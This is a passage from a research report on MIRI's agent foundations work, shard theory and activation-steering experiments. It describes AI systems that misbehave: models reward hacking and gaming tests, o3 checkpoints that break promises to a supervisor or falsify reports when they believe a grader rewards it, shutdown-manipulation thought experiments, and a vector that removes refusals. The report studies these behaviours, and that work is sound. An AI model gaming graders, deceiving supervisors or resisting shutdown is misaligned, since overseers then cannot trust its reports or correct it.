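A lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported that it had not needed to raise additional funds for some time. It projected spending $5.6 million in 2024 and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, so it planned to expand its other work in the year after the team left.

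### What MIRI does now

Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and that governments should prevent this. MIRI (2025) reported in its fundraising post that the book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that several members of the US Congress had said it influenced their thinking. MIRI also wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

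About seven people, including the two authors, worked full-time on communications. A separate technical governance team studied how countries could monitor the computing power used for AI. The team wrote a draft treaty with Soares, Yudkowsky and others, then developed it into a draft international agreement. MIRI mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" in a closing remark about its other activities.

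MIRI's budget shows how much its meaning of "research" has changed. Its middle projection for 2026 was about $8 million, including $2.3 million for research. But MIRI counts most of its governance work as research, so the amount for alignment research must be less than $2.3 million, possibly much less.

MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve before counting new donations. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, and nearly half of that was a matching grant, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The new money roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI could presumably now afford an agent foundations team as well as its policy work, but it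 described the money as a way to hire and carry out ambitious plans, and did not mention reviving the programme.

### Where the researchers went

That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not yet found funding, and had set up a page where readers could pay for his work by monthly subscription. He did not plan to change his research subject. Several people, some at MIRI, had told him it seemed better for him to carry on with roughly what he had been doing.

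This advice fits Laudan's distinction quite well. An organisation can decide that a line of work is a poor use of its own budget while people inside it think a particular researcher should continue. The advice would have been odd if they had believed the theory was false.

Demski's main programme is still tiling agents, the problem of how an agent can trust its successors, which Soares had also worked on. An agent can't predict in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Demski's stated motives are to find conditions under which AI systems will want to preserve the properties that make them safe, and to understand when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

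Demski also disagreed with some of his former colleagues about secrecy. Soares had argued that closed research would let people think more freely. Demski said that highly secretive work at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and his impression was that the lack of outside feedback significantly slowed research. He planned to open more of his research calls to the public.

The departures also affected Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*. When MIRI announced them, one reader asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would support themselves. Supporters tried to set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) as a shared organization for the former MIRI researchers. It applied for funding for several of them but received relatively little, and for a while it seemed they would have to apply separately.

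By 2026, AFFINE was mainly running events under its creator, Mateusz Bagiński. It held a seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty fellows, with Demski among the mentors. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes an intensive retreat in which participants taught one another and looked for new ways to frame the alignment problem. The organisers hoped to follow it with a year-long fellowship for about ten of the participants if they could find the money. They proposed to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months to prepare another event, and received a grant of $10,000.

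AFFINE says it aims to keep the field's "pre-paradigmatic frontier" alive, meaning work on questions that researchers do not yet know how to frame. It complains that incentives elsewhere in the field reward output and punish slow thinking about the least legible confusions. The complaint has some merit, since funders find it easier to judge a finished experiment than a better question. But if outsiders struggle to recognise a programme's best work, they will also struggle to tell when it has stopped producing any. Outsiders had the same difficulty with MIRI in 2019, when its researchers reported feeling less confused every week.

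### Is it any use for deep learning?

Critics of agent foundations say that it is of little use for systems built by deep learning, and the corrigibility paper shows why. The shutdown problem assumes that programmers can write down a utility function and install it. Developers of language models instead adjust billions of weights until the outputs score well, and whatever goals the model ends up with are not written anywhere they can edit. A proof that one formula is better than another does not help them decide what to change. Logical inductors are even further from practice, since nobody trains a network by running an endless market among all possible traders.

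This is a strong objection to using the results directly, but a weaker one to studying them. Soares and colleagues wrote that they did not plan to attach these buttons to real agents, and that the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like theirs. They hoped to learn from the toy problem what kind of reasoning keeps an agent from manipulating or deceiving its programmers and lets them reliably correct it. Even the failed attempts are useful. The agent that builds an arm to press its own button shows the risk of rewarding a system for accepting shutdown, including during training.

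Defenders can also point out that some of the ideas have become basic to later discussions of agency. Researchers who study the incentives of AI agents have proved that utility indifference removes the incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but doesn't make agents preserve equipment they need only for shutting down. A philosopher has proved further theorems that build on those in the 2015 paper, hoping to interest other philosophers and decision theorists in the problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead considers AI systems that have shutdown as a goal. Soares and colleagues had raised the problem that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein argues that the approach can overcome this problem and compares the approach with the 2015 framework.

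In this report's terms, MIRI set agent foundations aside, Demski and others still pursue it, and other researchers have absorbed part of it, mostly a set of problems and the reasons why simple solutions fail. That is a real contribution, but people can use the problems without believing that this kind of mathematics will solve them.

Another complaint is that MIRI has not published a postmortem of the programme. MIRI could excuse its silence about the undisclosed research by saying that the details might be dangerous, but that excuse hardly applies to theorems that have been public for years. Readers could learn from a postmortem whether the leaders thought the work was merely slow, or had come to doubt that a theory of ideal agents would ever help people understand much about neural networks. They have probably discussed this at length, since Demski wrote that taking part in the decision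 used up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

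## Shard theory: its claims and the objections to them

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began developing shard theory in 2022. They started with how brains and neural networks learn, whereas researchers in agent foundations had started with idealised agents and hoped to reach real ones. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. In Daniel Filan's 2023 interview with Pope on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, shard theory was introduced as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

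### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner assumed three things about the human brain. The cortex starts out wired more or less at random. It learns by predicting its own inputs, much as a language model learns by predicting the next token. It also learns by reinforcement, which strengthens the thoughts that led to a reward. Genes supply the learning process and some simple circuits that produce rewards, for instance in response to the taste of sugar.

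Their example is a baby who grabs at a pouch of juice and happens to get some in its mouth. The sugar circuit produces a reward, and the brain strengthens the computations that were active just before, a step called credit assignment. One of these might link seeing a pouch with reaching for it. The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is a little more likely to reach. At this point the baby has something close to a reflex, which does nothing when there is no juice around.

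Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict the world, and it develops a concept of juice that also covers a pouch hidden behind a chair. Thoughts that use this concept lead to juice more often than the reflex does, so reinforcement strengthens them too. The baby now has a juice shard, an influence on its decisions that past reinforcement created and that is active in certain contexts. The shard steers the baby toward juice, and the reward that shaped the shard need not appear in the baby's plans.

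CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives an example involving an adult. When a friend smiles, the person's reward circuits respond, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After this happens enough times, the person has a friendship shard.

Several shards are often active at once, and Pope and Turner described them as bidding for plans. The juice shard doesn't have to do any planning itself, but it influences the baby's planning in whatever ways led to juice in the past. If remembering the taste used to make the baby choose plans that ended in juice, the shard will tend to call up that memory. A baby with a juice shard and a shard for playing with adults may waver between a bottle and an interesting visitor, which would be odd behaviour for an agent with one consistent goal. The theory has no rule for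 how the bids combine.

One reader noticed that this closely resembles neuroscientists' account of the lamprey, a fish in which brain regions for actions such as mating and fleeing send competing signals to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through. The reader took this as independent support. A harsher critic thought nearly all of shard theory's true claims were already in the research literature under other names. That criticism is about originality, so both may be right.

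### The theory of people and the theory of AI

Pope and Turner made one set of claims about people and another about AI systems, and either could be true without the other.

Shard theorists claim that people learn most of their values, because genes cannot specify them directly. To specify a fear of death, for example, genes would have to attach fear to the concept of death. That concept forms as each person learns about the world, and nobody could predict exactly where in the brain it will form. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept "tree" in a trained network even when they can inspect every weight. It should be harder still for a genome, which is fixed before the brain exists, to attach fear to the right spot. Evolution must therefore have shaped values mostly through crude rewards and the settings of the learning process.

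Shard theory's proponents claim that training also forms shards in a neural network, that reward shapes these shards without becoming their goal, and that developers who understood the process could choose rewards that produce good values. They modeled the theory on people because people are the only general intelligences known to have human-compatible values.

A language model could be made of shards even if genes fixed half of what people care about, because it has no childhood or innate reward circuit for sugar, and its developers choose its rewards. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, made this point in 2022 but thought that a failure in the human case would still badly damage the theory's credibility. That seems right, because much of the evidence for the theory came from the human case.

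### Chan's nine theses

In December 2022 Chan divided shard theory into nine theses, warning that he was probably misrepresenting its proponents in places. Soares liked the summary enough to offer him a $3,000 prize for it. The theses vary widely in how falsifiable they are.

1. *Agents are well modelled as being made of shards.* Nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. Anyone can divide an agent's behaviour into fragments afterwards, so as it stands this can hardly fail.
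2. *Shards mostly care about concepts in the agent's model of the world, as opposed to sensations or reward.* This could fail. Experimenters can separate a thing from its usual appearance and see which one the agent pursues, although "mostly" leaves some room for exceptions.
3. *Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.* One prediction is that a shard won't use a method of influence that has never paid off before. Testing it requires finding the shard first.
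4. *The reward function is a poor model of what the agent optimizes for.* This could fail, and researchers have since tried to test it.
5. *Agentic shards will seize power.* An agentic shard is one that pursues its goal strategically in every context. The thesis has a direction but no timetable, so a system in which it hasn't happened yet proves little.
6. *The values an agent ends up with depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and relatively little on the network's architecture.* Both halves could fail. Researchers can train the same network on the same data in different orders, or different networks in the same order, and compare the results.
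7. *Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards.* A success would be impressive, but a proponent could blame any failure on a badly chosen schedule.
8. *"Goal misgeneralization" is not a problem for alignment.* The phrase refers to systems that learn a different goal from the one their reward expressed. Pope and Turner thought developers should aim directly at good final values and not worry whether these match the reward. This is advice about how to divide up a problem, and it is good advice only if developers can shape values reliably.
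9. *Shard theory is a good model of how human values form.* Psychology and genetics could count against this.

Chan had some evidence on the sixth and seventh. Small networks that learn a certain kind of addition do it by combining waves of different frequencies. A small transformer, the design behind modern language models, used three to five frequencies, while a simpler network of similar size used up to fifty. Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learned different frequencies. These mechanisms do addition and may have little to do with values. But if starting weights matter this much, a developer who controls only the rewards will struggle to control the outcome.

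Shard theory's claims about shards themselves are the hardest to test. One early defence was that a shard can't be used to explain just any behaviour, because each shard needs a history of reinforcement. A juice shard, for example, requires a past in which juice brought rewards. This requirement does constrain the theory, but psychologists can rarely check such a history for a person. AI developers can keep a full record of what they rewarded, so the theory should be easier to test on machines than on the people it was modelled on, provided somebody can say what a shard looks like inside a network.

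### Heritable values

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for some of the variation in many human values, including political attitudes. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that this contradicts the core of shard theory. If people's values came only from their own histories of reward, identical twins should not resemble each other so much more than fraternal twins do.

Defenders replied that a trait can be heritable without the genome containing a blueprint for it. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution is unlikely to have built circuits for algebra. Genes might instead affect how quickly a region of the brain learns, or how its neurons first connect, and so make some children better at mathematics. Genes could make some adults more conservative in a similarly indirect way.

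The reply is sound, but it makes the theory fit almost any degree of heritability, so twin studies can no longer support or refute it. A better test would look for specific reactions that appear regardless of a person's reward history. Steven Byrnes, who models the brain as a large learning system guided by a small hardwired one, illustrated this with disgust. He thinks the facial expression and the feeling are innate, while the concept of disgust and most of its triggers are learned. But the brainstem has direct access to tastes and smells, so some disgust needs no learning. Byrnes largely agreed that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions can be innate. He was unsure how much innate reactions contribute to more complicated tendencies such as deference to authority.

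In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make people's values less tied to the situations where they learned them. For example, someone who adopts a principle after thinking about it can apply it in a situation they have never faced.

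### What the alignment proposal leaves out

Turner's most concrete plan addressed an old practice problem in alignment, which is to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. The problem is useful because diamond is much easier to define than human welfare. Turner sketched how to train a robot, with people pressing a reward button, to produce a system that reliably cares about diamonds.

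Soares raised four objections. One was that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that steers towards diamonds but isn't generally intelligent. To make it intelligent, developers would have to train it on many other things, and the plan needs some reason to think that the robot would still care about diamonds afterwards. Thomas Kwa complained that it is hard to understand how rewards produce shards, and so hard to predict which values will form. John Wentworth asked why the robot wouldn't learn to do whatever gets the button pressed. In a well-known precedent, people trained a robot hand to grasp an object by judging its attempts on camera, and it learned to position itself in front of the lens so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

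Defenders mainly answered that people also learn by reinforcement, and many turn out kind and honest. Anyone who argues that reinforcement can't produce good values has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to people. One sceptic replied that people grow up among others of roughly equal power who punish bad behaviour, and that a very powerful AI would not. A defender answered that developers have an even greater advantage over the AI, because they control its rewards completely.

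The human case shows that some process of this kind can work, but not that developers know how to reproduce it. Controlling the rewards helps only while developers can distinguish good behaviour from a good imitation. Another defender argued that the theory might not need further research to work, because if networks readily pick up many values, including care for people, alignment could turn out to be easy. This could be true, but a developer deciding whether a system is safe to release needs evidence for it.

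### Does a system of shards become a maximizer?

A trained system with many limited and sometimes conflicting values may be less dangerous than one that pursues a single goal without limit. But it may not keep that mix of values. For example, someone who wants to be healthy learns to avoid walking past the sweet shop. Their desire for sweets is then triggered less often and gets less reinforcement, while their desire for health continues to be reinforced.

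Chan gave a toy model of this. Each shard has a strength *s*, and the agent follows it with probability proportional to e^*s*. If two shards are equally strong, the agent follows each half the time. If one rises to a strength of 3 while the other stays at 0, the agent follows the weaker one with probability 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%. If the stronger shard rises to 5, the agent follows the weaker one less than 1% of the time.

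Reflection could have the same effect more quickly. One reader wrote that if they could modify themselves, they would keep a few goals, such as having a positive impact, and drop others, such as desires for revenge and good food. This worried them because the goals they would keep felt more like things to maximize.

Chan listed the rise of agentic shards among shard theory's claims, but critics complain that the theory stops too early. One wrote that its advocates were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignored how rational agents emerge from shards. Turner replied that he had written about this once in some detail. Another defender pointed out that planning and evaluating would still be made of shards, however coherent the system became. That doesn't address the critics' worry about what the system would pursue.

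A more helpful answer is that shards might bargain with one another. *Shard Theory*, the introductory page on LessWrong, the forum where most of this debate took place, describes sophisticated shards as negotiating. A system that becomes coherent this way might keep some of each value, but the bargain would favour shards that are strong and clever when it happens. If an AI's kindness consisted of many small habits, each active only in certain conversations, there might be no shard able to negotiate for that kindness.

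### Is reward the target?

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner thought reinforcement learning would not usually produce agents like this.

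His argument rests on how the algorithms work. In the simplest kind of policy gradient method, the change in the network's weights after an action *a* in a situation *s* is

α · R · ∇ log p(*a* | *s*)

where α is a small step size, R is the reward, and the last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. The reward determines how far the weights move. Nothing in the formula tells the network what the reward was or gives it a reason to want more. Turner compared reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without becoming what the statue is about.

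Turner himself limited the argument in 2023, adding a note that the essay applies only to methods of this kind, in which the agent does not learn a model of its environment. Other methods train an agent to predict rewards and plan with those predictions, and one critic expected future algorithms to increasingly resemble these.

Chan countered that reinforcement learning selects for whatever gets high reward. An agent with few tasks can score well by pursuing something that correlates with reward, such as juice. As tasks become more varied, fewer such things keep working, so training should increasingly favour agents that aim at reward itself. Byrnes replied that developers don't want this and will change the training if they see it. Chan answered that developers also have to judge by some measure, so the whole process would select for scoring well on both that measure and the reward. He liked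 Rohin Shah's comparison, in which treating reward as the target is like Newtonian mechanics and treating it as a chisel is like general relativity. The first view is wrong in important ways but still a decent approximation.

The dispute resumed over language models that cheat on their tasks, such as programming systems that sometimes write a test's expected answers directly into their code. People call this reward hacking. Turner replied in a later essay that it is specification gaming, in which a system meets the specification in an unintended way, and that it is little evidence of whether the system values reward for its own sake. He cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward function, which by his count it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

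He also admitted a mistake in his 2022 argument that a system won't know about reward early in training and so will come to care about other things first, just as children love their friends before they learn about dopamine. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He withdrew the argument and came to consider reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. He had also drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions were wrong, but then decided that his claim had never been about specification gaming.

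The 2022 definition does include the distinction, so he did not invent it later as an excuse. He also published the conditions under which he would count his prediction as wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to produce a system that chooses reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time across varied situations, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. Few proponents of any framework have been this specific. The second condition is demanding, though, and a system could seek its grader's approval to a dangerous degree without trying to influence the reward signal.

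### Experiments on reward hacking and graders

Each task in the Reward Hacking Benchmark hides a tempting shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 took the shortcut 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning, took it 13.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning evidently encourages cheating, but these results don't show why the models cheat.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that earlier systems found hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and cheat on purpose. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that reasons this way may want to "solve the task" in a distorted sense. One reader of Turner's later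 essay thought this was true of OpenAI's o3, and doubted that o3 would seize its reward signal if it could.

Turner also co-authored an experiment that supports the chisel view. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's name on the forum) made a model more inclined to hack without rewarding any hacks. They had the model write answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking, kept only the honest answers, and trained the model on those without the prompt. They later added a count that may explain part of the increase in hacking. In half of its reasoning traces the model mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests. The training seems to have strengthened the thinking behind the answers as well as the answers, which is how Pope and Turner thought reinforcement works.

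In related work, Anthropic researchers found that a model that learns reward hacking in training can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, but not if developers describe the hacking as acceptable during training. Because the hacks earn the same reward either way, the result is hard to explain if reward alone determines a system's goals.

Turner had written that researchers had no reliable test of why a model acts as it does, and that even a model's remarks about reward could mean several things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, came closer to such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They called a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and measured this by changing that belief.

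They did this with thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, written as if some claim about the grader were true. Telling a model directly what the grader likes would not work, because the model might recognise a test and behave accordingly. The researchers trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wants X and the company's leaders want the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured the difference in how often the two copies do X. Teaching a model a single false belief would not be enough, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain style of code may start writing in it simply because it guesses that users like it too.

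The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then can't finish its work without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
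|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports. Across fourteen sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often in harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and the company's leaders, so the late checkpoint had not merely become better at absorbing documents.

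The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four evaluations the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. This may be because the unmodified model already leaned towards the grader. Changes between checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than the level at any one of them, and the main finding about o3 is a change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, also describes two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack. On one choice of coding style, training to hack raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For Kimi K2.5 the difference rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's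 impression that this model had taken up hacking less thoroughly.

These results fit Chan's 2022 argument better than Turner's. Chan expected broader training to produce systems that aim at reward, and sensitivity to the grader grew during o3's training. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, which is at least close to choosing reward without task completion. But the checkpoints did not try to tamper with a reward signal in these tests, so Turner's published conditions remain unmet. Højmark and colleagues also did not distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. In the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader suggested that a model may think of graders because instructions like "solve this problem"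 resemble schoolwork, and the text it learned from contains many pupils who worry about marks.

A shard theorist could accept all of this. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that may appear in some contexts and not in others, and a shard theorist could easily describe such an influence as a grader-approval shard, perhaps accurately. But if the theory can accommodate both a model that pursues juice and a model that pursues its grader's approval, neither result tests the claim that agents are made of shards. The claim that reward is a poor guide to what trained systems pursue is easier to test. It now looks weaker for systems that have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, though these experiments have not refuted it.

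### Attempts to look back

The original essay on human values drew 66 comments on LessWrong. A later question on the forum, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, listed Chan's nine theses and asked how they had held up now that people can read some of a model's reasoning. It drew a few short remarks and one long answer, which was that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but is "dangerously incomplete", because smarter systems will probably become maximizers and may come to treat reward as their target. The long answer did not go through the theses one by one or cite an experiment for or against any of them. The asker was still unsure whether the theory is supposed to hold after an agentic shard takes over, and planned to reread the old articles.

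Neither Pope nor Turner appears to have published a retrospective on the theory as a whole. Turner's essay on reward hacking reconsiders only the claim about reward. He explained in a forum comment why he had stopped writing about the theory, without saying that it was false. He had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt he was failing to get his intuitions across, and he was tired of people who didn't seem to understand the ideas telling him that everyone already knew them. Theoretical progress also seemed less important when he had not yet confirmed that real networks develop several shards for different situations. He decided to run experiments instead, and later said he had found evidence of such shards in a network that solves mazes.

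## The steering experiments of shard theory's authors

Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen maze-solving networks to study goal misgeneralization. Turner chose one of them for a project with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, two researchers he was mentoring. The team posted its first results on LessWrong in March 2023. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gave the academic account that October.

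### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The network controls a mouse in a maze. It receives a small picture of the whole maze, has no memory of earlier moves, and gives a probability for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. During training, the mouse started at the bottom left and received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5×5 block at the top right. By the end of training on 100,000 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time.

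Going to the cheese had nearly always meant going to the top right. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In one maze, it headed for the corner even when it was three squares from the cheese.

Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,200 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the maze's paths. The mouse's choice therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze. The researchers concluded that the network has several goals and that the context affects which one it pursues.

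### Moving the cheese inside the network

The team then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. In eleven of these channels, the location of the high numbers visibly changed with the location of the cheese in the maze.

To check what the eleven channels did, the researchers overwrote them with their values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels evidently carry information about where the cheese is, but they must also carry something else, or the first figure would have been close to zero.

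Next the team changed a single activation in channel 55, where cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6. They set it to 5.5 at a place with no cheese, and the mouse often walked to that part of the maze. This sometimes failed, and it worked best for places near the mouse's usual route to the top right. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese still attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

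In their other method, they ran the network on a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference between the two sets of activations the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the path to the cheese fell from 81% to 3%, according to the March 2023 post on Turner's website, TurnTrout.

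At first the team thought that subtracting the cheese vector might remove some of the mouse's motivation. If so, adding the vector should have made the mouse keener on cheese, but it did almost nothing. A cheese vector from one maze also usually failed in another unless the cheese was in nearly the same place. Grietzer suggested that the subtraction erased the cheese from one part of the network's view, and the mouse did often behave as if the cheese were not there. The study's most striking result may therefore be closer to hiding the cheese than to removing a desire for it.

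### Did the maze test shard theory?

Turner, Mini and Grietzer tried to make their project a fair test. Ten days before posting the results, they published a list of questions on TurnTrout so that readers could commit to predictions. One question was how likely the network was to have a single objective that it planned for, several goals active in different contexts, or something stranger. They also promised to share the results whether or not their hunches proved right.

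When a reader could not see what the results had to do with shard theory, Turner replied that his team had looked for shards and, he thought, found them. He said he would not have tried the project without the theory, but had not yet worked out carefully how much credit it deserved. His post three weeks after the results, "Definitive confirmation of shard theory", was an April Fools' joke. The academic paper more cautiously suggested that policy networks in general "may be well-understood" as having several context-dependent goals.

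Most people who had never heard of shard theory would also have expected a mixture, so finding one is only weak evidence for the theory. If two cues nearly always lead to the same reward, training does little to separate them, and a network may well learn both. Langosco and colleagues had already shown that the network sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese, and Turner's team chose that network partly for this reason. Suppose a reader gives shard theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks the mixture is 95% likely if the theory is true and 80% likely if it is false. Seeing the mixture should raise that 50% to only about 54%.

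Shard theory also suggests a better prediction, that a cheese shard will respond more strongly to cheese that looks close. If the cheese is ten steps from the fork in two mazes, but lies just behind a wall in one and on the far side of the board in the other, an agent that wants its reward as soon as possible should treat the two alike. Turner proposed checking for the effect of apparent closeness before the project began, and the team's first analysis found it.

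In a follow-up post, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner re-examined the factors that seemed to influence the mouse, allowing for correlations between the various distances in a maze. They found strong evidence that walking distance mattered and that the mouse was more likely to take cheese near the corner, but only weak evidence that straight-line distance mattered. The October paper nevertheless reports the straight-line effect, along with broadly similar findings in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

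Even a solid effect could be explained another way. The network is convolutional, so each of its early layers combines information only from neighbouring parts of the picture. This design alone might make cheese influence the mouse's moves more when the two are close together in the picture, regardless of how the network's values had formed. At least one prediction based on shard theory also failed. The team expected the mouse to choose cheese more often when the fork was close to the training corner, since that is more like the situations in which it had earned its reward. Their first analysis suggested the opposite, and the follow-up attributed the whole effect to a statistical artefact.

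The editing experiments have a similar weakness. Any network that finds cheese by sight needs some record of where the cheese is, and altering that record should redirect the network whether or not it is made of shards. The team also found channels for the cheese but did not identify a separate circuit for the corner, the other goal. They therefore could not observe two shards competing, which is the part of the theory that most needs evidence.

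The study helped show that researchers can find and alter something like a goal inside a trained network. But as a test of shard theory, it was mostly the kind Meehl complained about, which the theory could hardly have failed. It gave the theory's proponents a method that soon developed independently of the theory.

### Adding love to a language model

In May 2023 Turner and several collaborators posted results from trying the same trick on GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called the method activation addition. It works as follows:

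1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same length.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a number that sets how strong the effect should be.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the scaled vector to the activations at the start of the prompt, and let the model carry on.

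As a formula, this is

h′ = h + *c* · (h₊ − h₋)

where h stands for the activations on the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ for those on the two contrasting prompts, and *c* for the strength.

As an invented example, suppose the layer has only two activations. "Love" produces (3, 1) and "Hate" produces (1, 2), so subtracting the second from the first gives a steering vector of (2, −1). At a strength of 5, it becomes (10, −5). If the user's prompt produces (4, 6), adding the vector changes this to (14, 1), and the model continues from there. GPT-2-XL has 1,600 activations for each token, but the arithmetic is the same. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the steering vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

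Such examples are easy to pick selectively, and Turner and colleagues said theirs were the most compelling of three attempts, after some searching for prompt pairs that worked. They also measured the effects more systematically. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of the model's texts containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%, and had little effect on its answers to factual questions.

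A later version of the paper tested newer models. On Meta's OPT, steering reduced an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112. On LLaMA-3, which was less toxic to begin with, the score fell from 0.114 to 0.108. When the models had to continue a negative film review in a positive way, steering raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 42% to 67% and OPT's from 45% to 56%. Steering also made the text less fluent, by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in the film review tests.

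The comparison with prompting looks odd today because OPT was presumably bad at following instructions. Asking it to be less toxic raised its toxicity score to 0.200, and asking it to turn reviews positive lowered its success rate to 37%. Steering beat prompting on OPT, but this left open how the two would compare on better models.

Turner and colleagues did not present any of this as a test of shard theory. They explained that networks represent features of their input as directions among the activations, so moving along the "love" direction makes a text more loving. Other researchers had already proposed this explanation, and it doesn't depend on how values form. In one sentence, Turner and colleagues do speculate that the method changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities", which a shard theorist would find natural. But the results would have been the same if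 love and weddings were only topics, unconnected to the model's goals.

Turner did better on a different prediction. After seeing the cheese vector, he conjectured that researchers could deeply change a model's alignment-relevant properties with similarly simple arithmetic, such as adding a "niceness vector". He put a 60% probability on such edits being able to quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35% when other vectors failed on the maze network, then raised it to 65% after further results. In 2024, on TurnTrout, he called the conjecture "my most successful prediction ever".

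He had some evidence for this. For example, Arditi and colleagues had found a vector in 2024 that could sharply raise or lower how often a model refuses requests, and refusal matters much more for safety than whether a model talks about weddings. Whether this counts as changing a model "deeply" is less clear. The conjecture is about what people can do to a trained network, so it could be true even if shard theory were false.

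### Steering against prompting

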